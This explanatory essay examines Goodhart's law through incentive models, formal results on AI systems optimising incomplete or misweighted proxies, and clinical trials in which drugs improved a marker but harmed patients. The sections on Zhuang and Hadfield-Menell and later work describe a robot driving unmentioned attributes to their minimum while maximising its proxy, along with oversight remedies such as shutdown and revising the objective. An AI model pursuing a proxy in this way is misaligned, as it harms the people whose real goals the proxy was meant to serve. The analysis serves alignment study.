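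In the model, a teacher puts effort t1 into basic skills and t2 into higher-order thinking. The school gains B(t1, t2), and the effort costs the teacher C(t1, t2). The school sees only a test score, which equals t1 plus random noise with variance σ². It pays a fixed sum plus α for each point. The noise makes the teacher's pay uncertain, which a risk-averse teacher dislikes, so the joint surplus is

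```
B(t1, t2) − C(t1, t2) − ½ r α² σ²
```

where r measures the dislike of risk. The school chooses α to maximise this, knowing that the teacher will choose the efforts that maximise αt1 − C(t1, t2).

The result comes from the teacher's response. Let subscripts stand for rates of change, so that B1 is the gain from a little more t1, and C12 is the amount by which a little more t1 raises the cost of further t2. The teacher works on basic skills until C1 = α, and on thinking skills until C2 = 0, because nobody pays for those. (Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy some work and will do it without extra pay.) When α goes up, t1 goes up, and t2 has to change to keep C2 at zero. Each extra unit of t1 therefore changes t2 by −C12/C22. The best rate of pay is

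```
α = (B1 − B2 × C12/C22) / (1 + rσ²(C11 − C12²/C22))
```

The numerator is the value of one more unit of basic skills, minus the value of the thinking skills it displaces. It has the same form as *b* + *cd*/*a*, the effect of raising the nail count by changing the mould.

Suppose an extra hour on basic skills is worth 3 to the school but displaces half an hour of other teaching worth 8 an hour. The top of the fraction is then 3 − 4 = −1, so the school should not reward test scores. Ideally it would penalise high scores, but if teachers can freely lower scores, a penalty achieves nothing and the best rate is zero. A perfectly accurate test would not help, because the noise σ² appears only in the bottom of the fraction. If the two kinds of teaching make each other easier, however, C12 is negative and the school should pay more for scores than it otherwise would.

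Holmstrom and Milgrom also work out an extreme case, in which a worker minds only how much total effort the work takes, not how it is divided between tasks. A building contractor can spend time on finishing quickly, which the homeowner can measure, or on care and courtesy, which the homeowner can't. A job done with no care is worth nothing. For a flat fee, the contractor will work up to some number of hours and divide them as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for speed, however small, makes an hour spent on speed worth more to the contractor than an hour spent on care, so the contractor spends no time on care and the job is worthless. The flat fee is therefore best, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. In less extreme cases, the formula usually gives weaker incentives instead of none.

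As evidence, they cite research finding that, among makers of electronic components, the difficulty of measuring individual sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent agents. They also cite fast-food chains, where franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. They argue that because franchisees also own the restaurant's long-term value, strong rewards for short-term sales are less likely to make them neglect it. These patterns fit the model, but they show only which contracts firms choose, not whether other contracts would have done net harm.

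On a causal graph, the rate of pay is the action variable, and it affects the school's benefit along two paths, one through basic skills and the other through thinking skills. The second path exists because both kinds of teaching draw on the same teacher's energy. An employer can sometimes remove the second path by giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another, as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend. Measured effort is then a bottleneck for the first worker's choices.

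They also mention a South Carolina teacher who gave pupils the answers to statewide tests in 1989. That is a different failure, because she distorted the test scores as a measure of the pupils' skills without diverting effort from anything else.

### Attributes that share a resource

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, use a model without pay or noise, in which a human gives a robot an objective and the robot keeps changing the world to increase it. The state of the world is a list of L attributes, and the target is the human's utility, which rises with every attribute. The robot's objective is the proxy, which depends on only J of the attributes (J < L) and rises with each of those.

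The robot faces a lower bound on each attribute and a resource constraint shared by all of them, written C(s) ≤ 0 for a state s. C now stands for resource use, and it increases strictly with every attribute.

They first prove that if the world settles in a state that maximises the proxy, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its lower bound. If one were above its bound, the robot could reduce it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes. The proxy would rise, so the original state can't have been the maximum. The proof doesn't use the human's utility, so it doesn't by itself establish that anybody is worse off.

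They call optimisation *u-costly* if pushing the proxy to its limit leaves utility at or below u. They prove a necessary and sufficient condition for optimising any incomplete proxy to be u-costly for any u, however low, as long as an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every u, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, nobody can keep changing the world in one direction forever without running out of resources or pushing utility below u.

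The main step of the proof uses the same swap. For any fixed u, the set of states with utility of at least u is compact, so the proxy reaches its maximum over the set at some state in it. From that state, the robot can slightly reduce an unmentioned attribute and raise a mentioned one, provided the lower bound leaves room. The proxy is then higher than in any state with utility of at least u, so a robot that pushes the proxy to its limit ends up with utility below u.

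For the converse, suppose the set isn't compact. Then some attribute can tend to plus or minus infinity while utility stays at or above u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy that a robot can push to its limit by moving through such states, so that utility repeatedly returns to at least u.

### A case with two attributes

Neth gives a small example in which the target is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x*, and the resource constraint is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The best state has *x* and *y* both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Maximising *x* pushes *y* to its lower bound, which is 0 in Neth's version. Other lower bounds give these results:

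| Lower bound of *y* | Final proxy (*x*) | Final target (*x* + *y*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

Changing the lower bound from 0 to −10 raises the proxy by only 0.07 but lowers the target by almost 10. The robot makes this trade because *y* has no weight in its objective.

The starting point also matters, as in the disc example. With a lower bound of 0, a robot that starts from (3, 3) reduces the target from 6 to 4.25, while one that starts from (2, 2) raises it from 4 to 4.25.

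### Objections to the compactness condition

Neth uses the example starting at (2, 2) to argue that compactness is too weak to explain why proxies fail. Compactness holds in this example, yet maximising the proxy improves the outcome, because *y* can't fall far enough to cancel the gain.

Neth also argues that compactness is too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a lowest possible value. The nail factory's output, for example, can't be worth less than nothing, so the compactness condition fails, but switching from 5-gram to 1-gram nails still loses the factory more than 6,000 roubles.

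Neth proposes two conditions in its place. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every state with the highest possible utility, some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum. If it holds, maximising the proxy can't lead to the best state. *Actual Balance* requires that some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum now, and that every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. If it holds, maximising the proxy leads to net harm. In the example with a lower bound of 0, Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2). It also holds for a factory that makes 5-gram nails and could make them as light as 1 gram.

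Actual Balance assumes most of the conclusion, because little is left to prove once we know that the optimiser will drive an attribute to its minimum and that any such state is worse than today's. Its advantage is that people can often judge whether it holds. A university department that counts publications can ask whether any number of papers would make up for their having no significance. It needs only to compare states, not to measure their value on a scale.

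Neither set of conditions indicates how soon the harm occurs. The proofs concern the final state, and they assume that the optimiser continues until the proxy can rise no further.

### What the assumptions mean on a causal graph

The attributes are direct causes of utility, and the robot's choices are the action variables. Those choices affect utility through the mentioned attributes and through the unmentioned ones, which are the parallel nodes. The shared constraint links the proxy to the parallel nodes, since the robot can raise the proxy further by taking resources from them.

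The assumption that C increases with every attribute is strong, because it means that everything people care about draws on the same pool of resources. If making nails stronger used no iron, money or time, a manager who maximised the number of nails would gain nothing by weakening them. Their strength could still fall as a side effect, but the theorem would not imply it.

The assumption that utility always rises with each attribute means that no attribute can have a best level, such as the 100,000 nails that the town could use. The lower bounds limit how much damage can occur through the parallel paths. Unlike Wentworth's argument from a Pareto optimum, the theorems don't require earlier optimisation, because they describe the end of the process rather than its first steps.

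Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to websites that recommend content, using four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best state has all four at 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises revenue plus engagement quality ends with those two at about 7.07 and the others at 0, for a total of about 14.1. It does net harm if the website's utility started above 14.1.

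This constraint fits the theorems only while no attribute is negative, because lowering an attribute further below zero would use resources instead of freeing them. With lower bounds at zero, the loss can't exceed 5.9, so the example illustrates net harm but not unlimited harm. The numbers are invented, but the structure fits recommendation quite well, because all the items on a page compete for the same space and the same user's attention.

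### The proposed remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies rely on an attribute's *sensitivity*, which is the rate at which utility rises with the attribute divided by the rate at which resource use rises with it. Moving resources from one attribute to another raises utility, at first, only if the second is more sensitive. This is the same comparison as the earlier one between exchange rates and effects on the target.

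Their simplest remedy is to make the robot leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. The human then gives it a proxy that matches true utility as long as those attributes stay at their present values. If the robot starts from (2, 2) and must keep *y* at 2, it can raise *x* to 4, for a total of 6. On the graph, holding the unmentioned attributes fixed removes the arrows from the robot's choices to the parallel nodes, so the mentioned attributes form a separating set. This is difficult because the robot has to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

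Another remedy is to let the human change the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This guarantees nothing if the robot can be wasteful, because it might destroy a great deal of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone could react. The only safe choice would be to switch the robot off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which doesn't destroy resources and reduces unmentioned attributes only to raise mentioned ones. If the proxy consists of the J most sensitive attributes, small steps by such a robot are certain to raise utility. The human then looks at the new state and chooses the attributes again.

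In the two-attribute case, a human who can mention only one attribute and starts from (1, 3) would tell the robot to raise *x*. At (3, 3) the attributes are equally sensitive and the guarantee no longer applies, although the best state has both at 3.32. The guarantee also requires that the robot works slowly enough for the human to keep up and lets the human change its objective.

Combining the remedies gives the stronger result that the world converges to the best state, provided the robot keeps the unmentioned attributes fixed and always trades between the most and the least sensitive ones. Neth objects that people would have to be able to measure any attribute when its turn comes and know how much it matters. People who could do that would have little need for a proxy.

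Neth suggests a less demanding rule, which is to stop optimising the proxy when things start getting worse and look for a better one. This requires knowing only whether the target is rising or falling. Even that can be hard to tell, because the damage may be delayed or something unrelated may be affecting the target at the same time.

### Proxies that mention everything

A proxy can also include every attribute and still combine them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with every attribute but may trade them off at different rates from the ones people want. The paper proves that, for a bounded set of feasible states, some such proxy will bring the target down to a given level or below, however the optimiser works, if and only if the target is that low at some point on the Pareto frontier. This holds because,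 for any point on the frontier, some increasing function ranks it above all other feasible points.

In one example, an AI system runs a restaurant and has a goal that includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Some proxies that increase with both still lead the system to sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

How wrong the weights have to be depends on the shape of the frontier. In the two-attribute case with a lower bound of 0, suppose the proxy is *wx* + *y*, where the correct weight *w* is 1. Maximising the proxy with a weight of 2 gives a total of 6.47, only 0.17 below the best. The weight has to reach 19 before the robot pushes *y* to zero, as it would if the proxy omitted *y*. The frontier for the nail factory's moulds curves inwards, and no choice of weights there led to the best mould.

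Cross and colleagues also drop the attributes and ask how closely a proxy must agree with the target across all possible states. If there are finitely many states and none is perfect, a large error at one state can be enough to cause a catastrophe, because the optimiser may choose that state. In a continuous and bounded world, some catastrophic proxy exists however small the permitted disagreement is. Such a proxy can match the target almost everywhere but have a narrow spike at the worst state. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that this proxy is not very natural, and that they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

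### The proxy as the target plus a discrepancy

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as the target plus a discrepancy, without using attributes or a graph. They model optimisation as drawing options at random and keeping only those with a proxy score above some threshold, where a higher threshold corresponds to optimising harder. For most of their results, they assume the discrepancy is independent of the target.

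What happens then depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how quickly large values become rare. As an invented example, suppose half of all options are good, with a target value of 1, and half are bad, with a value of 0. This table gives the share of good options among those that pass the threshold:

| Threshold | Normal discrepancy | Exponential discrepancy | Power-law discrepancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
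| 1 | 76% | 73% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 73% | 57% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

To pass the threshold, a good option needs a discrepancy one unit smaller than a bad option does. If the discrepancy is normal with a standard deviation of 1, exceeding 4 is about 110 times as likely as exceeding 5, so at a threshold of 5 almost all the options that pass are good. If it is exponential with a mean of 1, needing one unit less always makes an option about 2.7 times as likely to pass. With the power law used here, the chance of exceeding *x* is 1/*x*³ for any *x* above 1. Exceeding 100 is only 3% more likely than exceeding 101, so being good hardly helps an option pass a very high threshold.

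El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive the same patterns more generally. When the target and the discrepancy are both normal, the average target keeps rising, although its correlation with the proxy among the selected options fades very slowly to zero. When the target is bounded, the average levels off if the discrepancy is exponential, and rises and then falls back if it follows a power law. When both follow power laws, the result depends on which has the heavier tail. If the target does, the highest-scoring options are mostly good, and the proxy becomes an excellent guide.

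El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule is that when the discrepancy between the proxy and the target is heavy-tailed, choosing fewer than about the top 14% of options may be counterproductive, even if the proxy has a correlation of 0.99 with the target.

The fall in the power-law case has been called a strong Goodhart's law and described as harmful, but it is a fall from the peak, not a net harm. As long as the discrepancy is independent of the target, a better option is at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one, so the options that pass are at least as good, on average, as options picked at random.

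This kind of selection can do net harm only if the discrepancy depends on the target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the discrepancy has a heavier tail for worse options, so the average target value falls without limit as the threshold rises. The discrepancy has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the target, so checking only its mean and variance would not reveal the problem.

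Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine dependence in more detail. If the target and the discrepancy are jointly normal and the target varies more, raising the threshold still increases the average target without limit. They call this case benign because the average target keeps improving even though the correlation among the selected options goes to zero. They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large discrepancies occur mostly when the target is low. The average target then falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail. A heavy tail is therefore not the only thing that matters, though one constructed case doesn't show how common this is.

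The attribute model produces this kind of dependence. If the target is *x* + *y* and the proxy is *x*, the discrepancy is −*y*, the negative of the omitted part. A lower bound on *y* therefore gives an upper bound on the discrepancy. Once the robot has used up the shared resource and passed the best balance, each further cut in *y* makes the discrepancy larger and the target smaller.

Light tails protect people who select among existing options, but not people who intervene. In the earlier linear model with two paths, raising the proxy through the action variable lowers the target even if all the random terms are normally distributed.

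The account based on discrepancies therefore suits choosing from an existing pool, such as ranking research papers by citations or picking one of many trained models by its test score. The attribute model suits deciding how to divide a limited resource, and the multitask model suits designing pay schemes for people who divide their own effort.

Some cases combine selection with intervention. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the algorithm has already shown. The proxy was the user's estimated satisfaction, calculated as if tastes drifted more slowly than they do. Among 100,000 candidate algorithms, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with the target. But the candidate with the highest proxy score scored only 986 on the target, while the best candidate scored 56,539. Selecting by the proxy therefore missed a large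 gain, but establishing net harm would require a comparison with an average candidate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real systems.

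## Drugs that improved a marker and harmed patients

Clinical trials give firmer evidence than simulations. Researchers assign a treatment at random, measure the surrogate, and count how many patients die or fall ill. If clearly more of the treated patients die, the treatment caused the extra deaths, even if it improved the surrogate.

When a trial finds that a drug improved a marker but harmed patients, the result doesn't prove that the harm came through a parallel path, because the trial measures only the drug's total effect. Confounding or a failure of transitivity could also explain the result. Researchers have had to investigate each drug separately to look for such a path, with mixed success.

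### Anti-arrhythmic drugs

After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) reports that over a quarter of a million Americans a year received encainide or flecainide, two of these drugs.

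The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppression prevents sudden death. It enrolled only patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress, then randomly gave them either the drug or a placebo. After an average of 10 months, the deaths among patients assigned to encainide, flecainide or their placebos were as follows:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
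| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart disease | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

Fleming and Powers write that the drugs tripled the death rate. But the totals, which NEJM Clinician (1991) also gives in its summary of the final report, show that the rate was about 2.4 times as high with the drugs, with roughly 48 extra deaths per 1,000 patients.

In the hypothetical heart-drug example from Chen and colleagues, the extra deaths came from patients whose heartbeat the drug made less regular. This is less likely to explain the deaths in CAST, because everyone in that trial had already shown that a drug could suppress their extra beats. It's still possible, because a drug that suppresses extra beats at the start of a trial might not do so months later.

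The extra deaths from arrhythmia suggest that the drugs caused fatal rhythms by a route that a count of extra beats doesn't capture. The drugs may also have made heart attacks more likely to kill. Eleven patients on the drugs died of a new heart attack with shock, against three on placebo, although non-fatal heart attacks were equally common in both groups. The investigators concluded that the mechanism was unknown, while Fleming and Powers think the likely cause was "off-target" effects, meaning effects other than the intended one.

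CAST also does not show whether suppressing the extra beats helps patients. The beats might simply be a sign of a damaged heart. The drugs' other effects killed about 48 patients in every 1,000 if suppression did nothing, and about 58 if it saved 10.

A second trial, CAST-II, tested another suppressant, moricizine. In the first 14 days of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on the drug died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who took a placebo or nothing. Among patients who continued into the long-term phase, there were 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It therefore seems unlikely that a quirk of one drug explains the whole pattern.

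### Torcetrapib

People with more HDL cholesterol tend to have fewer heart attacks. Torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports the ILLUMINATE trial, in which 15,067 patients took either torcetrapib with a statin or the statin alone.

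After a year, HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72.1% and LDL had fallen by 24.9%. But the rate of major cardiovascular events was 25% higher than with the statin alone, and the death rate was 58% higher (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%). Investigators had planned to follow patients for an average of 4.5 years, but NEJM Clinician reports that the trial ended after a median of 550 days because of the deaths.

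In the cholesterol example from Spirtes and Scheines, the problem came from adding HDL and LDL together. Torcetrapib raised HDL and lowered LDL, as recommended, but still harmed patients. So even knowing HDL and LDL separately was not enough to predict this drug's effect on patients.

The drug also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg. Levels of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt, went up as well. This gives at least three possible routes to the outcome:

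- torcetrapib → CETP blocked → higher HDL and lower LDL → fewer events
- torcetrapib → more aldosterone → higher blood pressure → more events
- torcetrapib → CETP blocked → some unknown harm → more events

The aldosterone route is the obvious explanation to consider, since high blood pressure is known to cause strokes and heart attacks. Barter and colleagues found some indirect support for it. Treated patients had a higher risk of death if their potassium had fallen, or their bicarbonate had risen, by more than the median amount. Aldosterone can cause both changes.

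Other findings fit less well. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose more had lower mortality than those whose pressure rose less, and that deaths from non-cardiovascular causes also seemed to increase. In HCPLive's *The HDL-C Conundrum*, Dr Rader cites two imaging trials in which torcetrapib did not substantially worsen plaque build-up in the arteries. Faster plaque build-up therefore probably didn't cause the deaths.

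The potassium and blood-pressure results are not very strong evidence, because nobody randomised patients to a large or small change in either measure. For example, patients with failing hearts might be less able to raise their blood pressure and also more likely to die, which could hide a harmful effect of higher blood pressure.

Barter and colleagues concluded in 2007 that torcetrapib had an off-target effect, but they could not rule out harm from blocking CETP. Harm from blocking CETP would affect every drug that raises HDL in this way, whereas harm through aldosterone would be specific to torcetrapib.

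Fleming and Powers caution that evidence supporting a surrogate for one type of drug may not apply to another. Trials of statins had supported using cholesterol as a surrogate for heart attacks and deaths. But torcetrapib is a different action variable from a statin, with different side effects, so those trials could not show that cholesterol would reliably predict its effect on those outcomes.

### Fluoride for brittle bones

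Sodium fluoride makes bones denser, and denser bones usually break less easily. A four-year trial published in 1990 tested it on 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who had already fractured vertebrae. Half took 75 milligrams a day, half took a placebo, and everyone took calcium.

Compared with placebo, fluoride increased bone density by 35% in the lower spine and by 10% to 12% at two sites in the upper thigh bone, but reduced it by 4% in the shaft of the radius, a forearm bone. The fluoride group had 163 new vertebral fractures and the placebo group had 136, a difference that could be due to chance. But the fluoride group had 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 24 in the placebo group.

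The investigators had measured part of a parallel path. Spongy bone, which makes up most of the spine, became denser, but the hard outer bone that makes up most of the radius shaft became less dense. A doctor who checked only the spine would have missed the 4% loss in the radius. That loss seems too small to have tripled the number of fractures, though, and density at the hip had gone up.

The investigators had also suspected that the new bone might be weaker than its density suggested, and the spine results fit this. Bone density in the spine rose 35% without reducing fractures there, so either density doesn't protect the spine or something cancelled its benefit. But the weakness is inferred from the fractures, so the fractures can't also confirm that weak bone explains them.

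In *Clinical trial of fluoride therapy in postmenopausal osteoporotic women*, a further analysis of the same trial, Riggs, O'Fallon and colleagues (1994) followed 50 of the treated women for up to six years. They grouped the years of observation by spinal bone density. The rate of vertebral fractures fell to 24 per 100 person-years as density rose from 0.6 to 1.2 grams per square centimetre, but was 52 per 100 person-years at a density of 1.6.

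When Riggs and colleagues considered several variables together, higher bone density went with fewer fractures, except where density had risen quickly or blood fluoride had risen a lot. The harm may therefore not be explained simply by the treatment pushing density past its best level. Two women with the same density might face different risks depending on how they reached it, as could two people with the same total cholesterol.

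The dose is therefore the main alternative explanation. More than half of the women on fluoride had to reduce their dose because of side effects, and Riggs and colleagues thought lower doses might moderately reduce vertebral fractures. A letter to the editor in *Effect of fluoride on postmenopausal osteoporosis* (Kanis, Mallette and colleagues) argued that the trial's design may have magnified the risks and minimised the benefits.

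*Sustained-release sodium fluoride in the management of established postmenopausal osteoporosis* reports much better results from a slow-release form that keeps fluoride in the blood below toxic levels. Spinal fractures fell by 70% to 80%, and the hip fracture rate was no different from placebo. However, when Haguenauer, Welch and Shea (2000) combined the available trials in *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures*, they found that fluoride did not reduce vertebral fractures and that higher doses led to more fractures elsewhere. High doses clearly seem to cause harm that spinal density does not reflect, but it is less clear whether lower doses help.

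### Higher haemoglobin targets

Failing kidneys produce too little erythropoietin, the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production, so patients with kidney disease often become anaemic. Those with more severe anaemia have more heart attacks and die sooner. Synthetic erythropoietin reliably raises haemoglobin, the protein in red cells that carries oxygen.

Fleming and Powers describe a trial that resembles the linear model with two paths. The Normal Hematocrit trial gave 1,233 patients with end-stage kidney disease either a standard or a high dose. The marker was haematocrit, the percentage of blood volume that red cells occupy. In the two groups combined, the risk of death was about 30% lower for each extra 10 points of haematocrit. The high dose raised haematocrit, but it also increased the rate of death or heart attack by 30%, affecting 38 more patients than the standard dose.

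Fleming and Powers stress that within each group, even those on the high dose, patients with a higher haematocrit did better. One likely reason is that the sickest patients respond worst to the drug, so a low haematocrit is partly a sign that a patient was already in danger.

Two later trials involved patients who were not on dialysis. *Correction of anemia with epoetin alfa in chronic kidney disease* reports the CHOIR trial, in which 1,432 patients had a haemoglobin target of either 13.5 or 11.3 grams per decilitre. In the higher-target group, 125 patients died or had a heart attack, a stroke or a hospital stay for heart failure, compared with 97 in the lower-target group. Quality of life improved by similar amounts in both groups.

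The larger trial, TREAT, compared the drug darbepoetin with a placebo in 4,038 patients who also had diabetes. Patients on placebo got darbepoetin only if their haemoglobin fell below 9. *A Trial of Darbepoetin Alfa in Type 2 Diabetes* (Pfeffer, Burdmann and colleagues, 2009) reports a median haemoglobin of 12.5 on the drug and 10.6 on placebo. On the drug, 632 patients died or had a cardiovascular event, against 602 on placebo, so there was no clear overall effect. But 101 patients on the drug had a stroke, against 53 on placebo.

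TREAT therefore showed harm to one outcome but no clear net harm. For every 1,000 patients, the drug led to about 24 more having a stroke and 97 fewer needing a blood transfusion. About 55% of patients on the drug had a worthwhile improvement in fatigue, compared with 49% on placebo. Pfeffer and colleagues judged that for many patients the risk of stroke would outweigh the benefits. They were also worried about patients with a history of cancer, of whom 14 of the 188 on the drug died from cancer, compared with 1 of the 160 on placebo.

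Not every trial found harm. *Normalization of hemoglobin level in patients with chronic kidney disease and anemia* reports 58 first cardiovascular events among patients given a normal hemoglobin target and 47 among those given a lower one, which is compatible with no difference.

These drugs might cause strokes in two ways. They might promote blood clots directly, which would be a parallel path. Or the extra red cells might thicken the blood, in which case the harm would pass through haemoglobin itself, with no need for a parallel path. Haemoglobin would then have a best level, above which raising it further would do harm.

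Skali, Parving and colleagues (2011), in *Stroke in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, tried to find out how darbepoetin caused the extra strokes in TREAT. They matched each patient who had a stroke with 10 similar patients from the same treatment group who had not, then compared measurements from the 90 days before the stroke. Among patients on darbepoetin, the most recent haemoglobin reading was 12.3 in those who had a stroke and 12.5 in the others. Blood pressure, platelet counts and drug doses didn't differ either. The extra strokes came late in the trial, whereas haemoglobin had risen early.

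This counts against the idea that thicker blood was responsible, but not decisively. Nearly everyone on the drug had the same haemoglobin target, so Skali and colleagues compared patients whose levels differed little. That comparison can't show what happens when haemoglobin rises from 10.6 to 12.5.

The clotting explanation has some direct support, since 41 patients on darbepoetin had clots in their veins, compared with 23 on placebo. But there were also twice as many strokes caused by bleeding on darbepoetin (14, compared with 7 on placebo), which clotting would not readily explain. Those stroke numbers are small, so the difference could be chance.

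Szczech, Barnhart and colleagues (2008), in *Secondary analysis of the choir trial epoetin-α dose and achieved hemoglobin outcomes*, found that patients in CHOIR who needed high doses had worse outcomes. Among patients who reached their assigned target, a higher target didn't increase risk. These results don't show that the dose caused the harm, because doctors give high doses to patients who respond poorly, and these patients may be sicker to begin with. The adjusted analysis also didn't suggest that the higher target harmed patients through the dose.

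The evidence on erythropoietin shows that a higher haemoglobin level is a poor guide to patients' health, but not why. Fleming and Powers attribute the harm at least partly to off-target effects on clotting and stroke. They may be right, but failing to find a link with the measured variables is weaker evidence than finding the causal path.

### One marker, different results

Diabetes drugs show how much depends on the treatment. Doctors often judge these drugs by HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous few months. Fleming and Powers compare two ways of lowering it:

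- Rosiglitazone lowered HbA1c, but on the evidence they had in 2012, it increased cardiovascular disease and deaths.
- In the ACCORD trial, a more intensive treatment strategy lowered HbA1c by a further percentage point and increased mortality.

Empagliflozin, sold as Jardiance, improved a marker and also helped patients. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved it because it lowered blood glucose. Two years later, results showed that it also reduced cardiovascular deaths. The fall in glucose had correctly predicted a benefit, but this doesn't mean it prevented the deaths. Other treatments that lowered glucose did not have the same result, so some of empagliflozin's benefit may well have come through another path.

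Fleming and Powers list ACCORD among the off-target failures and suggest that dangerously low blood sugar may have been involved. If so, the harm came through glucose itself. Average glucose can be the same whether levels are steady or swing between high and low, so an improved average doesn't rule out dangerous lows.

Markers can also fail to predict a benefit. Researchers testing interferon for chronic granulomatous disease, a rare immune disorder, had considered using the body's ability to kill bacteria as the main measure. Interferon did not detectably improve that ability, but it reduced serious infections by 70%. In a Swedish trial of two whooping cough vaccines, one reduced cases by 85% and the other by 58%, but the less effective vaccine produced more of two leading antibodies. Fleming and Powers think the better vaccine probably worked through immune responses to its other ingredients.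 This parallel path is more plausible than most because the manufacturer had put those ingredients in the vaccine.

### How regulators use markers

Fleming and Powers sort the measures that trials use into four levels:

1. Outcomes that matter to patients in themselves, such as death, stroke or a painful fracture.
2. Surrogates that trials have validated for a particular disease and type of treatment, such as blood pressure for several types of blood-pressure drug.
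3. Surrogates that nobody has validated but that are reasonably likely to predict a benefit, such as a large delay in tumour growth in some cancers.
4. Measures that merely go along with the outcome, such as haematocrit in kidney disease.

HbA1c is at the second level, but only as a guide to damage in small blood vessels, not to heart attacks or deaths.

The FDA's Accelerated Approval programme can rely on measures at the third level. The FDA used it to approve the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because the drug reduced visible amyloid plaque in the brain. *Resilience Measures* reports that later results showed no effect on patients and that the manufacturer withdrew the drug. The trial record is disputed, though, so the safer claim is that nobody has established a benefit.

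A drug can fail to help patients without harming them, and such a failure doesn't require a parallel path. Plaque might have little effect on symptoms by the time patients receive treatment, or the drug might remove too little of it or remove it too late. Fleming and Powers illustrate how timing can mislead with two drugs that dissolve clots after a heart attack. Reteplase restored blood flow in more patients than alteplase after 60 and 90 minutes, but it did not save more lives in a trial of 15,000 people. Researchers then re-examined the earlier data and found that reteplase had restored flow in fewer patients at 30 minutes (27% against 39%).

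### How often surrogates and outcomes agree

People may remember these trials because the results were shocking, and a list of failures can't show how often surrogates fail. Studies that collect all the trials of a given kind are more useful for that.

Fleming and Powers describe an analysis that an FDA advisory committee considered in 2005. It covered studies with a total of 500,000 patients and examined five classes of blood pressure drug separately, since each might have its own side effects. The drugs' effect on blood pressure predicted their effect on stroke very well, their effect on heart attacks and deaths less well, and their effect on heart failure poorly.

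In cancer research, the results vary widely. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, report how well a treatment's effect on a surrogate predicts its effect on a later outcome across trials. They use R², the share of the variation between trials in the later effect that the effect on the surrogate accounts for:

| Setting | Surrogate | Later outcome | Trials (patients) | R² (95% interval) |
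| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer, drugs before surgery | No cancer left at surgery | Survival without relapse or similar events | 12 (11,955) | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) |
| HER2-positive breast cancer, drugs after surgery | Survival without disease | Overall survival | 8 (21,480) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |
| Advanced bowel cancer, older trials | Survival without progression | Overall survival | 10 (1,744) | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) |
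| Advanced bowel cancer, more recent trials | Survival without progression | Overall survival | 22 (16,762) | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) |

In the breast cancer result in the first row, the surrogate predicts very well which patients will do well. Those with no cancer left at surgery had less than half the rate of later events. But knowing that a treatment cleared the cancer in more patients was almost no help in predicting whether it would prevent more of those events.

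Buyse and colleagues give several possible reasons why patients may not live longer even though their tumours respond to a drug. One is side effects, because the drug's lethal toxicity may rise in proportion to the benefit that comes through the surrogate.

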